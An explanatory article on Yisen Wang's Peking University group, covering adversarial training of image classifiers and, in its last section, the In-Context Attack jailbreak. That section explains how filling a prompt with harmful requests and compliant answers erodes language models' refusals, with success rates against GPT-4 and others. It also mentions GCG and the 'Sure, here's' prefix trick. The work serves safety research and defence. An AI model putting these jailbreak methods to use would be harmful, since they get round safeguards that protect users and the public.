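# Yisen Wang's group at Peking University: adversarial training and in-context jailbreaks

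## The group and the two problems it studies

Yisen Wang, an assistant professor at Peking University, studies why neural networks fail on inputs chosen to make them fail, and how to make them more resistant. He has worked on two versions of this problem with students and collaborators, including Zeming Wei. The older problem concerns image classifiers, which can name the wrong object after a change to a photograph too small for most people to notice. The standard remedy, adversarial training, works far better on the training images than on new ones. The newer problem concerns language models such as GPT-4, whose developers train them to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Wei, Wang and three co-authors showed that placing a few example exchanges in the prompt before the real request can weaken or strengthen those refusals.

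### The people

Peking University's page on Yisen Wang lists his main interests as the theory of self-supervised learning, trustworthy machine learning and graph learning. He received his doctorate in computer science from Tsinghua University in 2018, according to Peking University's 2020 faculty entry. He had also visited James Bailey at the University of Melbourne, according to an older laboratory page. Bailey and Xingjun Ma, another Melbourne researcher, then co-wrote much of his early work with him. The best-known work from before he joined Peking University is MART, a training method that Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. Wang was then affiliated with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and his co-authors were in Los Angeles, in Melbourne and at the retailer JD.com.

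Wei was an undergraduate in mathematics at Peking University until 2025. Wei's homepage has no updates after the middle of that year. By March 2026 Wei was publishing from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the affiliation given in *TrinityGuard* (2026), by Kai Wang, Biaojie Zeng and colleagues. *TrinityGuard* presents a framework for testing systems built from several AI agents.

Only some of Wei's papers belong to Yisen Wang's line of research. The two co-wrote the in-context paper (2023) and papers on fairness between classes in adversarial training (2023), features that several classes share (2025), and a defence that retrieves safety examples to suit the incoming prompt. Wei's separate series with Meng Sun covers explaining recurrent networks and safeguarding language models through their internal representations. Neither Sun nor Yisen Wang is an author of Wei's 2024 paper relating adversarial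 training to a method called sharpness-aware minimization.

Yifei Wang, Yichuan Mo and Ang Li also recur in the work of Yisen Wang's group. Yifei Wang was a doctoral student in mathematics at Peking, co-supervised by Yisen Wang, and had moved to MIT by the time of the in-context paper. Mo and Li co-wrote that paper at Peking. Li is still there and shares first authorship of the group's most recent work, Chen, Li and colleagues' *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026).

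### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. For images, researchers limit the change with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most an attacker may change any pixel value. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8.

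Whether a change to an image is designed to cause errors matters more than the size of the change. Chen and colleagues tested LVR, a model that answers questions about images. On one benchmark, it got 72% right with clean images and 64% with random noise added. When they searched for the most damaging noise within 4/255, accuracy fell to 0.33%.

Adversarial training means training the model on such examples, generated afresh against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that nearly everyone has used since:

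$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x'_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_w(x'_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_w$ the network with weights $w$, and $\ell$ the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the version $x'_i$ of each image, within the budget, with the highest loss. In the outer minimization, the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those versions, and then the attacker starts again on the changed network.

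Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one small step:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x' + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\, \ell(f_w(x'), y)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose one red value in a photograph is 100, the budget is eight levels, and the step size η is two. The attacker runs the photograph through the network and computes the gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel value slightly would raise or lower the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. If raising the red value would increase the loss, PGD changes it to 102; if lowering it would, PGD changes it to 98. PGD updates all the other values at the same time by the same rule. After four steps upward, the red value is 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, which is outside the budget, so the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$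 returns it to 108.

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) used these settings in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, with ten steps per image. Ten steps of two levels each add up to twenty levels, more than the sixteen-level width of the allowed range, so a value that first moves in the wrong direction can still cross to the other side. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so ten-step adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

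### Robustness in training and in testing

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under attack. Wu, Xia and Wang trained a mid-sized network, a PreAct ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data). At the end, its robust accuracy was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images. This difference of 41 percentage points is the robust generalization gap. They note that the corresponding gap in ordinary training on clean images always stays under ten points.

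The gap between training and test robustness can widen while both improve, so it doesn't show by itself whether the later training helped. In this run, test robustness peaked at epoch 103, just after the scheduled learning-rate cut at epoch 100, and then fell while training robustness kept rising. This pattern is called robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter documented it across several datasets in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) and concluded that stopping training early matched the gains of almost every refinement of adversarial training proposed until then. Wang's collaborators have offered more than one explanation for robust overfitting.

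### Why the measuring attack matters

All of these percentages depend on the attack used to measure them. PGD raises the loss but may not reach the maximum, so it can miss a damaging image within the budget. A model's score under any one attack is therefore an upper limit on its true robustness.

The MART paper, by Wang, Zou and colleagues, starts from what its abstract calls a "simple, yet easily overlooked fact", which is that adversarial examples are defined only for images the model classifies correctly before they are perturbed. Adversarial training nonetheless perturbs every image, including those the model already gets wrong. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in their survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, recount the team's experiment to find out which images matter more. A network trained with ten-step PGD classified 87% of its training images correctly.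 The team selected the 13% it got wrong and a sample of the same size that it got right. Retraining without perturbing the misclassified images sharply reduced final robustness, while leaving the correctly classified sample unperturbed changed it only slightly.

The MART loss turns this finding into a weight:

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) \cdot \big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

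The first term, a "boosted" cross-entropy, penalizes the network for giving the correct class too little probability on the attacked image $x'$, and for giving any single wrong class too much. In the second term, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the network's probabilities shift between the clean image $x$ and the attacked one. The last factor gives this shift more weight when the network is less sure of the correct class on the clean image. If the network gives that class a probability of 0.9, the shift counts for 0.1 of its full value; if it gives only 0.2, the shift counts for 0.8. The weight changes gradually, so there is no sharp line between images the network gets right and images it gets wrong.

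The main competing method to MART was TRADES, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues' *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). TRADES also penalizes the shift between clean and attacked images, but it applies the same weight β to every image. Its other term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. Wu, Xia and Wang report results for both methods on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. Under PGD-20, the twenty-step version of the attack, MART has a robust accuracy of 58.56%, compared with 56.33% for TRADES.

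Under AutoAttack the order reverses, with TRADES at 53.08% and MART at 51.10%. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 so that evaluations would not depend on tuning. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and one of these uses a different loss. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth tries square patches of noise without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowers TRADES's score by about three points and MART's by more than seven. A plausible reason is that MART's training loss changes the network's outputs so that the gradient of the ordinary loss, which PGD follows, is a poorer guide to the worst image. MART still gives a network real robustness, but PGD-20 overstates it relative to TRADES.

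In an earlier paper, *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proposed a score for how nearly PGD has finished its search on a given image. A score of zero means that no small move within the budget would raise the loss further. They found that well-converged examples help late in training but are unnecessary and may even hurt at the start, so their schedule begins with weak attacks and requires lower scores as training goes on. They measured their improvements with PGD and similar attacks, a year before AutoAttack came out. Given what happened to MART's lead, those results are weak evidence that the schedule makes a network harder to fool in general, rather than just with PGD.

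Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, because it is a fixed set of attacks that was not designed against any particular defence. An adaptive attack is designed to break a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the original evaluations of those defences had already included attempts at adaptive attacks.

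### From images to language models

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection that includes harmful material. Its developers then train it to be helpful and to decline certain requests, such as for instructions for making a weapon. This safety training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't remove the model's ability to write them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give a harmful answer anyway. People write some jailbreaks by hand, for instance by placing the request in a fictional scene or telling the model to begin its reply with "Sure, here's". Others are found by computer search. The best known search method, GCG, adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the request and repeatedly swaps them for others that make the model more likely to comply. Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate,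 the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

The same models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt contains three film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then an unlabelled fourth, the model will label the fourth. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this to safety in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Their In-Context Attack fills the prompt with harmful requests and compliant answers, while their In-Context Defense pairs such requests with refusals. The examples need not resemble the request that follows them.

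In text, as in images, the attacker searches for the worst input. Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search in one study, using PGD on images and GCG on arithmetic word problems, with a short string of tokens placed before the question. A token can't be shifted by two levels the way a pixel value can, so GCG uses the gradient only to list promising substitutions, then tests a sample of them and repeats the process from the result. Five tokens found this way cut the accuracy of CODI, a small model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words, from 56% to about 4%. Three tokens cut it to about 8%.

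The budget used for images does not carry over to text. Even for images it is partly a convention. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) calls the setting of ε "arbitrary" and points out that some common values permit changes that people can see. But because the field shares this convention, robust accuracies at 8/255 can be compared across papers. Text has no such unit. Chen and colleagues limit the number of added tokens and require that the correct answer stay the same, but a number of tokens can't be converted into a change in pixel values. A jailbreaker is under even less constraint, because the prompt doesn't have to pass for some harmless original and can be as long as the model will accept. An attack success rate therefore means little until one knows what the attacker was allowed to do, such as how many demonstrations the prompt could hold or how many attempts each request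 got. It also depends on who or what decides that a reply is harmful, whereas an image classifier's answer only needs checking against a label.

Adversarial training did not carry over easily either. In 2023, Wei and colleagues judged it "somewhat impractical and ineffective" for language models, given the number of parameters and the amount of data. That judgement was outdated within months, when Mazeika and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters against jailbreaks that GCG kept updating during the training. Wei and colleagues had meanwhile put their defence in the prompt, which adds at most 2% to the computation and doesn't change the weights.

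## Three explanations of why adversarial training overfits

Yisen Wang and his collaborators have explained robust overfitting in three ways. In 2020 they linked it to the network's sensitivity to small changes in its weights. In 2023 they blamed the scheduled cut in the learning rate, which lets the network memorize fragile patterns in the attacked images. In 2025 they argued that late in training the network stops using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

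### Sharp minima

Training adjusts a network's weights until the loss is low. Researchers call this minimum sharp if moving the weights slightly raises the loss steeply, and flat if it barely changes the loss. In ordinary training, flat minima tend to go with good results on new data. Two earlier teams looked for the same link in adversarial training and didn't find it. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang attribute this to how those teams measured the loss. The teams attacked the images once, using the original weights, and kept the same images while moving the weights. An attack made for one set of weights is weaker against another, so the measured loss was too low.

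Wu, Xia and Wang generated new attacks at every point instead. They found that the loss was flat around the weights until test robustness peaked, then grew sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. The same pattern held for other networks, datasets and learning-rate schedules. It also held across training methods, since TRADES, MART, early stopping and training with extra unlabelled images all produced flatter minima and smaller gaps than plain adversarial training.

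To go beyond correlation, they trained for flatness directly. Adversarial Weight Perturbation (AWP) adds an attack on the weights to the usual attack on the images:

$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|} \; \rho(w+v)$$

Here $\rho$ is the adversarial loss, $v$ is the change to the weights, and $l$ indexes the layers. The limit γ is relative because the absolute size of a layer's weights means little. In many networks, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 doesn't change the output. With γ at 0.005, the change to a layer can be at most 0.5% of that layer's norm.

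For each batch, PGD first attacks the images. AWP then moves the weights from $w$ to $w+v$, one step in the direction that most increases the loss of the whole batch. It computes the training gradient there, applies the update and subtracts $v$ again. Using the gradient from a nearby point with high loss pushes the network towards regions where the loss at nearby points is lower.

The theoretical argument uses a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of result that limits the test error of a randomly perturbed network. With $u$ as random Gaussian noise added to the weights, it has the form

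$$\text{expected test error at } w+u \;\le\; \rho(w) + \big(\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)] - \rho(w)\big) + C$$

where $\rho$ now counts errors on attacked training images. The middle term is the average rise in error when noise moves the weights, which is a measure of sharpness. If the noise scales with the weights, $C$ is constant for a given amount of data. The worst-case rise is at least as large as the average rise, so AWP keeps the middle term small by attacking the worst case.

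On CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18, AWP raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.79% to 55.39% at the best checkpoint and from 44.44% to 54.73% at the last. This cut the drop between the two checkpoints from 8.35 percentage points to 0.66. Training took about 8% longer.

The bound doesn't fully explain this success, because it concerns random changes to the weights. When Wu, Xia and Wang trained with random changes, small ones didn't affect sharpness, and ones large enough to flatten the minimum made training harder and lowered robustness. Flatness alone doesn't ensure robustness either. Early stopping gave the flattest minimum of the methods they compared, but not the most robust network, because it stopped at about 60% training robustness, about 20 points lower than at epoch 200. AWP with γ = 0.02 also gave a very flat minimum and a small gap between training and test robustness, but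 both were lower.

### An unbalanced game

Sharpness describes the overfitted network but does not explain what made it sharp. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, treat adversarial training as a game between the attacker and the trainer. They argue that overfitting begins when the trainer becomes too strong for the attacker.

Their account builds on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which proposed that images contain "non-robust features". These are patterns that predict the class well but that people can't make sense of and small perturbations can overturn. On this view, when PGD makes a network mistake a dog for a cat, it has added faint patterns that really are correlated with cats.

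At a high learning rate the network can't fit such fragile patterns closely, and robustness stays level. The usual schedule then cuts the rate to a tenth, and the smaller steps let the network fit fine detail around individual images. It learns to classify the attacked dog as a dog despite the cat patterns, and so learns to treat some cat patterns as signs of a dog. This raises robustness on the training images, but an attacker can now add more cat patterns to a test photograph of a cat to make the network classify it as a dog.

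Wang and colleagues compared training with and without the cut in learning rate. Test robustness held steady to the end of a very long run when they left the rate alone. Overfitting followed the cut at whichever epoch they made it, and bigger cuts made it worse. They also tested later versions of the network on attacked training images that had fooled it at epoch 60. The later network classified most of these images correctly if the rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% if it had not.

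The shortcut idea also predicts a pattern of mistakes. If the model often classified attacked dogs in the training set as cats before the cut, it should classify attacked cats in the test set as dogs more often after it. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes. The correlation grew after the cut and stayed close to zero when training had no cut. The errors also became more symmetric, with cats taken for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. The sharpness explanation does not predict these results, so they are the most distinctive evidence for the game explanation.

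Overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack. As Wang and colleagues raised the training budget ε from zero, overfitting grew, peaked near 10/255 and then shrank. They reason that a weak attack adds few fragile patterns to memorize, while a very strong one adds patterns that are too hard to memorize even after the cut.

Their remedy, ReBAT, restrains the trainer in two ways. It cuts the learning rate by a smaller factor. It also keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first network's recent weights, and adds a loss term that penalizes the first network when its predictions on attacked images move away from the copy's. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10.

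| Training method | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint | Clean accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.94% | 45.87% | 87.04% |
| AWP | 53.32% | 53.38% | 85.61% |
| ReBAT | 54.78% | 54.80% | 85.52% |

Both remedies remove the overfitting but lower clean accuracy by about a point and a half. ReBAT's lead over AWP is less certain. Wu, Xia and Wang reported 54.04% for AWP on the same architecture, and 56.17% when they combined it with TRADES. But they took the highest test score at any checkpoint, while Wang and colleagues used the stricter method of choosing the checkpoint with separate validation images.

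### Are fragile features useful?

The game explanation requires fragile features to be patterns that training and test images share. Ilyas and colleagues had supported this by perturbing images towards a wrong class, relabelling them as that class and training a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the network did well on clean test images, so it must have learned from the added patterns.

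In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) set a harder test, reasoning that a truly useful feature should help under any method of training. Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang co-wrote both this paper and the one on the game. The team built one dataset containing only fragile features and another containing only robust ones, and trained networks on each in four ways. One was ordinary supervised learning. The other three used no labels and had the network match altered copies of an image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. The team then trained a simple classifier on top of each network and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieved on the full images. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of that accuracy under all four methods. Fragile features did well under supervised learning but kept only 31% of it under the worst method. Li and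 colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

They also challenged the claim that robust features in the data are enough to make a network robust. An ordinary network trained only on the "robust" dataset scored about 12% under AutoAttack, even at half the usual budget.

Wang and colleagues reply that their explanation only requires fragile features to be useful for supervised classification. That seems right, since this kind of adversarial training is supervised. They also repeated the relabelling experiment with attacks made during adversarial training and reached more than 55% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 10% with random labels. The disagreement is mostly about what should count as "useful", and it only slightly weakens the game explanation.

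Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the fragility more to the network than to the images. Through superposition, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. An attacker can then activate many overlapping features a little to produce a large change in the one that matters. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis found only indirect signs that adversarial training reduces overlap, and they could not test whether overlap makes the network more vulnerable. If they are right, the "cat patterns" come partly from how a network packs its features, though a network could still memorize them after the learning rate is cut.

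### Lost shared features

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute overfitting to the network no longer using features that several classes share. A standard label puts all the probability on one class. Wheels are evidence for both a car and a truck, so a network that relies on them gives "truck" some probability when shown a car, which adds to the loss. Early in training, wheels still help reduce the loss because they rule out frogs, birds and most other classes. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only cars have. It then can't use wheels to recognize a car in a new image when an attack damages those features.

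To measure this, Wei and colleagues use the network's last layer, which computes each class's score by multiplying internal features by weights and adding up the results. For each class $i$, they average these products over attacked test images of that class, feature by feature, and get a vector $A_i$. Their measure, class attribution similarity (CAS), adds up the positive cosine similarities between the vectors of different classes:

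$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max\!\left(\frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\; 0\right)$$

CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of classes, so CAS can range from 0 to 90. In a PreAct ResNet-18, it rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at epoch 108, when test robustness peaked, then fell to 9.0 by epoch 200. Robust accuracy at those epochs was 36.9%, 47.8% and 42.5%. CAS does not directly measure robustness, since the network had a lower CAS at epoch 200 than at epoch 10 but was more robust. Wei and colleagues found that CAS also fell from the best checkpoint to the last on two other datasets and in a vision transformer.

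Results with soft labels fit the explanation well. In distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher network's probabilities, so a car's label might be mostly "car" and partly "truck". Training then puts less pressure on the student to discard features that cars and trucks share, such as wheels. With distillation, CAS hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints, and robust overfitting was mild.

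Wei and colleagues also prove a theorem about artificial data with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. A feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier gives weight $w_1$ to a class's own feature and $w_2$ to its shared ones. With a penalty λ on large weights, adversarial training arrives at

$$w_1 = \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\right)$$

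The extra term $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ arises because the strongest rival class is whichever one shares the larger feature value. If μ is 1 and σ is 0.5, the classifier drops the shared features once ε passes about 0.36, but keeps the class's own feature up to 0.5. Yet a second theorem shows that raising $w_2$ up to $w_1$ always improves the chance of beating any given rival under attack. If the labels are softened by 10%, the classifier keeps the shared features until ε reaches about 0.41.

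So the loss can undervalue features that would help. However, overfitting doesn't occur in the theorem's setting. The classifier learns from the whole distribution rather than a limited set of images, so its training and test robustness are the same.

### One process or three?

The experiments differ in how directly they test a cause. AWP nearly eliminates overfitting, but random weight changes fail to, which suggests that AWP may do more than flatten the minimum. The learning-rate experiment is cleaner because cutting the rate alone triggers overfitting. But a lower rate also changes much else, so this experiment can't show by itself that memorizing fragile patterns causes the overfitting. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by adding extra fragile patterns to the training images. Test robustness then fell further, and the drop was much larger with the learning-rate cut than without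 it.

The evidence for lost shared features is mainly correlational. Distillation changes the labels rather than changing CAS directly. The runs also cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. CAS began to fall soon after the first cut, and the fall could be a side effect of memorization.

The explanations may describe a single process in which the learning-rate cut lets the network memorize, memorization produces a sharp minimum, and the network's features change along the way. Wang and colleagues take roughly this view. They describe AWP as restraining the trainer and soft labels as correcting what it memorizes, and ReBAT also produces flatter minima. The explanations conflict on whether test robustness falls because the network has learned something harmful or lost something helpful. Both accounts can explain the effect of strong attacks. Wei and colleagues found that networks trained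 at 12/255 and 16/255 had a lower CAS even at their best checkpoint, so they had fewer shared features to lose.

Work from outside the group favours the harmful-memory explanation. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 ResNet-18 networks by six methods and found 5,217 training images that every network misclassified at its peak. They argue that a teacher that is confident about such images forces the student to memorize noise, which eventually outweighs the robust features the student has learned. They prove this for a simplified two-layer network. In their experiments, soft labels from an overfitted teacher made overfitting worse, and some highly robust teachers also caused severe overfitting. Wei and colleagues could attribute the first result to the overfitted teacher having lost its own shared features, but the second is harder to explain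 that way.

An experiment could separate these two explanations. Researchers would train a network to epoch 100 at a constant learning rate, copy it and cut the rate in every copy. One copy would continue as usual. A second would get a penalty that keeps CAS near its peak, with ordinary labels. A third would train without the images that the network still got wrong under attack. If the loss of shared features causes the decline, the penalty should prevent it even while the network memorizes old attacks. If memorization causes it, the penalty should leave the decline and the symmetric errors in place, and removing the images should reduce both. The MART results suggest that removing those images would also lower peak robustness, so researchers would compare how far each copy drops from its own peak. Measuring sharpness in every copy would show whether it can change independently of shared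 features and memorization. A first step that would take less compute is to track CAS in a long run without the rate cut. If CAS falls while test robustness holds steady, losing shared features isn't enough to cause overfitting.

### Where image robustness stands

Larger networks and more data have brought bigger gains than any of these remedies. The top CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), has an accuracy of 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first, and the 98 leaderboard models in *VanillaBench* (July 2026) include none from after 2024. A modified version of the model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%.

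Bartoldson and colleagues used a very large network, a WideResNet-94-16, and 300 million synthetic images from an image generator. Their training method was mostly familiar, with the TRADES loss, ten-step PGD, averaged weights and slightly softened labels. More data also helped a small network. A PreAct ResNet-18 reaches 51.22% with ReBAT and no extra images, while RobustBench lists one at 58.50% that trained with 100 million synthetic images.

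In the runs that Bartoldson and colleagues used to study scaling, the network saw nearly every image only once, so it had little to memorize. We would expect these runs to succeed if the game explanation is right, but their success doesn't rule out the explanation based on lost shared features, because Bartoldson and colleagues also softened the labels.

Closing the remaining gap through scale would take a huge amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues project that robustness will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images. Roughly one image in ten no longer looked like its original label, so part of the shortfall comes from allowing the attacker to make changes large enough to alter what the picture shows.

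## How a few demonstrations change what a model refuses

Safety training leaves a language model able to give harmful answers, and in their 2023 paper Wei and colleagues argue that the conversation before a request can make such answers likely again. Examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests make the model more likely to comply, while examples of refusals make it more likely to refuse.

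The first version, from October 2023, tested the In-Context Attack on one small model, Vicuna-7B. The attack success rate rose from 0% with no demonstrations to 10% with one and 44% with five. The May 2024 revision covers more models, including GPT-4, and presents a theory of how many demonstrations the attack needs.

### Two distributions in one model

The theory treats the model as a mixture of two distributions over text:

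$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda) P_S$$

$P_H$ tends to produce harmful answers and $P_S$ safe ones. After safety training, the weight λ on $P_H$ is small but not zero. Conditioning a mixture on text shifts weight towards the component that assigns the text higher probability, so each demonstration of compliance shifts some weight to $P_H$.

Wei and colleagues assume that both components give the requests themselves the same probability, so only the answers count as evidence. They also assume that within each component, an answer depends on its own request and on nothing earlier in the conversation. Finally, they assume that each harmful answer in the demonstrations is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as probable under $P_H$ as under $P_S$.

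The argument is easiest to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 1% has log-odds of −4.6. If $w_k$ is the weight on $P_H$ after $k$ harmful demonstrations, with requests $q_i$ and answers $a_i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{w_k}{1-w_k} = \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{P_H(a_i \mid q_i)}{P_S(a_i \mid q_i)} \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + k\Delta$$

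Each demonstration therefore adds at least Δ to the log-odds. Wei and colleagues define risk as the expected harm of the next answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that after $k$ demonstrations the risk falls short of the risk under $P_H$ alone by at most $(2/\lambda)e^{-k\Delta}$. Requiring this shortfall to be no more than ε, and taking logarithms, gives the number of demonstrations that is enough:

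$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 2 + \ln(1/\lambda) + \ln(1/\epsilon)}{\Delta}$$

Here ε is a tolerance on risk, not the pixel budget of the earlier sections. The bound for safe demonstrations has the same form, with 1−λ in place of λ, and gives the number of refusals that brings the risk to within ε of the risk under $P_S$.

Suppose Δ is 1, λ is 0.001 and ε is 0.1. For harmful demonstrations, the terms are 0.69, 6.91 and 2.30, which add up to 9.9, so ten demonstrations are enough. For safe demonstrations, the middle term is almost zero, so three are enough. The number of harmful demonstrations needed depends on λ only through its logarithm, so if safety training made λ a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only seven more.

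The figure of three refusals comes from a loose step in the proof, so its contrast with ten doesn't explain why refusals work in smaller numbers than compliance. With no demonstrations, the mixture's risk on a plain harmful request exceeds the risk under $P_S$ by at most λ, which is 0.001. That is already far inside the tolerance of 0.1, so no refusals are needed. Refusals matter when the request comes with a jailbreak, but the theorem doesn't cover that case because its first assumption excludes requests whose own wording favours $P_H$. One could extend the theory by counting the jailbreak as extra evidence for $P_H$. The number of refusals needed would then depend on how strong the jailbreak was.

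### The success rates

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. They drew the requests for the demonstrations at random from the same list and averaged the results over three draws. To judge each reply, they searched it for stock refusal phrases and gave it to a language model trained to recognize harmful answers. Where the two checks disagreed, a person decided. Blanks in the table mark prompts too long for a model's context window.

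| Demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 (0613) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

All four models date from 2023. With five demonstrations, GPT-4 still refused the requests, while Vicuna answered almost half of them. GPT-4 began to comply between five and fifteen demonstrations.

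HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, is a better test of whether the effect carries over to new requests, because the demonstrations still came from AdvBench. The attack success rate against GPT-4 on HarmBench rose from 11% without demonstrations to 65% with twenty. HarmBench's published rates for the same model are 43% for TAP and 39% for PAIR, two attacks in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

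The group's figures do not all agree. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Wei co-authored, reports 0% for this attack on Llama-2-7B, while the table has 58%. Most of the gap comes from the number of demonstrations. Mo and colleagues used five, and Wei and colleagues had measured only 12% with that number.

The judging also differed. Mo and colleagues checked only for refusal phrases, so an evasive or useless reply counted as a successful attack if it contained no stock apology. This may be why their rates are higher for Vicuna (56% against 45%) and GPT-4 (10% against 1%). It doesn't readily explain why their rate is lower for Llama-2. Phrase matching can also undercount successes, when a harmful reply includes a disclaimer, but the choice of demonstrations or the system message could equally explain the lower rate. With five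 demonstrations, a change of set-up changes the result by around ten percentage points.

### Does every demonstration count the same?

Later demonstrations added less to the log-odds of success than earlier ones. For GPT-4, the log-odds rose by about 4.4 between five and ten demonstrations, by 1.5 between ten and fifteen, and by 0.1 between fifteen and twenty. For Vicuna, the first demonstration added about 2.2, the next four about 0.6 each, the five after that 0.4 each, and the last five almost nothing.

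This is a loose test, because the theory concerns single requests and a success rate averages over many. Suppose each demonstration adds exactly 1 to every request's log-odds of success, but half the requests reach even odds at eight demonstrations and half at fourteen. The average success rate would be 2% at five demonstrations, 45% at ten and 87% at fifteen. The log-odds of that average would rise by 3.5 between five and ten demonstrations and by 2.1 between ten and fifteen, although each request's log-odds rose by 5 both times.

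There may also be a ceiling, because even $P_H$ alone might not answer every request in a way that the judges count as harmful. If it gave harmful answers to 82% of requests, GPT-4's results would imply that the log-odds of $P_H$ rose by 4.6, 3.0 and 1.1, which is still a slowdown but a much milder one than without a ceiling.

Mixing the two kinds of demonstration also tests whether their effects simply add. If they do, one refusal should lower the log-odds by the same amount however many harmful demonstrations accompany it. In Wei and colleagues' test on Vicuna, one refusal lowered them by about 1.5 when the attacker used ten harmful demonstrations, but by only 0.3 with five. Averaging blurs this comparison too, but a fivefold difference is hard to reconcile with simple addition.

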